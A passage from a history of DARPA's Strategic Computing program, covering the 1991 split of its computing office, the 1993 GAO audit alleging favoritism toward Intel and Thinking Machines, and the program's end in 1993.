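Fields left before the new program began. As part of a wider effort to develop high-definition displays, he had used DARPA money to support an American company that was considering Japanese investors. Competitors complained, and President George H. W. Bush's administration, which opposed government attempts to pick commercial winners, removed him in April 1990. His successor, Victor Reis, was more careful about politics.

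The White House was wary of the supercomputing program for the same reason, but in the fall of 1990 Congress gave DARPA money to start its part of the work. DARPA spent more than $17 million on 41 projects in fiscal 1991. Bush then included the program in his 1992 budget, with an extra $49 million for DARPA. He signed the High Performance Computing Act in December 1991.

In June 1991 DARPA split ISTO into two offices, led by the two men who had been running it. Squires became director of the Computer Systems Technology Office, and Boehm of the Software and Intelligent Systems Technology Office, which included AI.

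One interpretation is that the split marked the failure of Strategic Computing's central idea. In 1983, its planners had expected faster computers to make AI possible and AI to create demand for faster computers. By 1991, Squires had the computers but few AI programs that could take advantage of them. The simpler explanation is that Congress had provided new money for supercomputers, and the growing program needed its own office.

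The new money from Congress better explains the timing of the split. DARPA had been managing parallel computers, chips and networks as a separate program since at least March 1990, but that program was formally established within the agency only when Congress funded it. The failure to combine AI with fast hardware helps explain why DARPA divided the office where it did. If the AI projects had depended on Squires's machines, DARPA would have had a strong reason to keep them together.

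### The 1993 audit and the end of Strategic Computing

By 1993 DARPA had the largest budget of any agency in the High Performance Computing program, $275 million out of about $800 million. Rival manufacturers and some researchers complained that DARPA favored two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, investigated at the request of the House Armed Services Committee.

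GAO's *High Performance Computing* (May 1993) largely upheld the complaint. DARPA had helped laboratories obtain 44 computers from Intel and 24 from Thinking Machines, but had made no major purchase of new machines from the two companies' main current rivals. DARPA defended the policy as a way to test early prototypes that it had helped develop. Researchers and manufacturers told the auditors that two or three machines would have been enough for that, and many of the later ones were finished commercial products. The auditors worried mainly that researchers would overlook promising designs because they could not get access to them. *GAO Criticizes ARPA on Architecture Research* (Osuna and Weingarten, 1993) pointed out that the auditors did not find serious misconduct.

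The auditors also concluded that software for the machines was too primitive to make them useful. Programmers lacked good languages, compilers and development tools, and parallel machines had outperformed conventional supercomputers on only a few applications. Outside experts accused DARPA of "overemphasizing hardware," much the same complaint Amarel had made years earlier. DARPA's 1993 budget included $119.5 million for computing systems and $49.7 million for advanced software and algorithms. DARPA replied that it had invested substantially in software, but GAO thought the agency needed to do far more to reach its goal of a thousandfold increase in useful computing power by 1996.

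The auditors also criticized DARPA's secrecy. It had published no annual report on Strategic Computing since 1988. Officials said that researchers had been using the reports to decide what to propose, and that DARPA wanted more original ideas. That may be true, but the silence also protected a program that had not delivered the machine intelligence promised in 1983. Fields had not mentioned Strategic Computing by name when he testified on DARPA's budget in March 1990.

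Hardly anyone noticed when Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, after spending just over $1.0 billion in ten years. Squires lost his job that August, probably because of the charges of favoritism. The new Clinton administration was also more interested in connecting people to networks than in building the fastest possible computer. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

DARPA reorganized its computing offices several more times. In the early 2000s it reused the initials of ISTO's predecessor, IPTO, for an office that worked on AI. In 2010 it merged that office into a new Information Innovation Office, which has since managed much of the agency's AI research.
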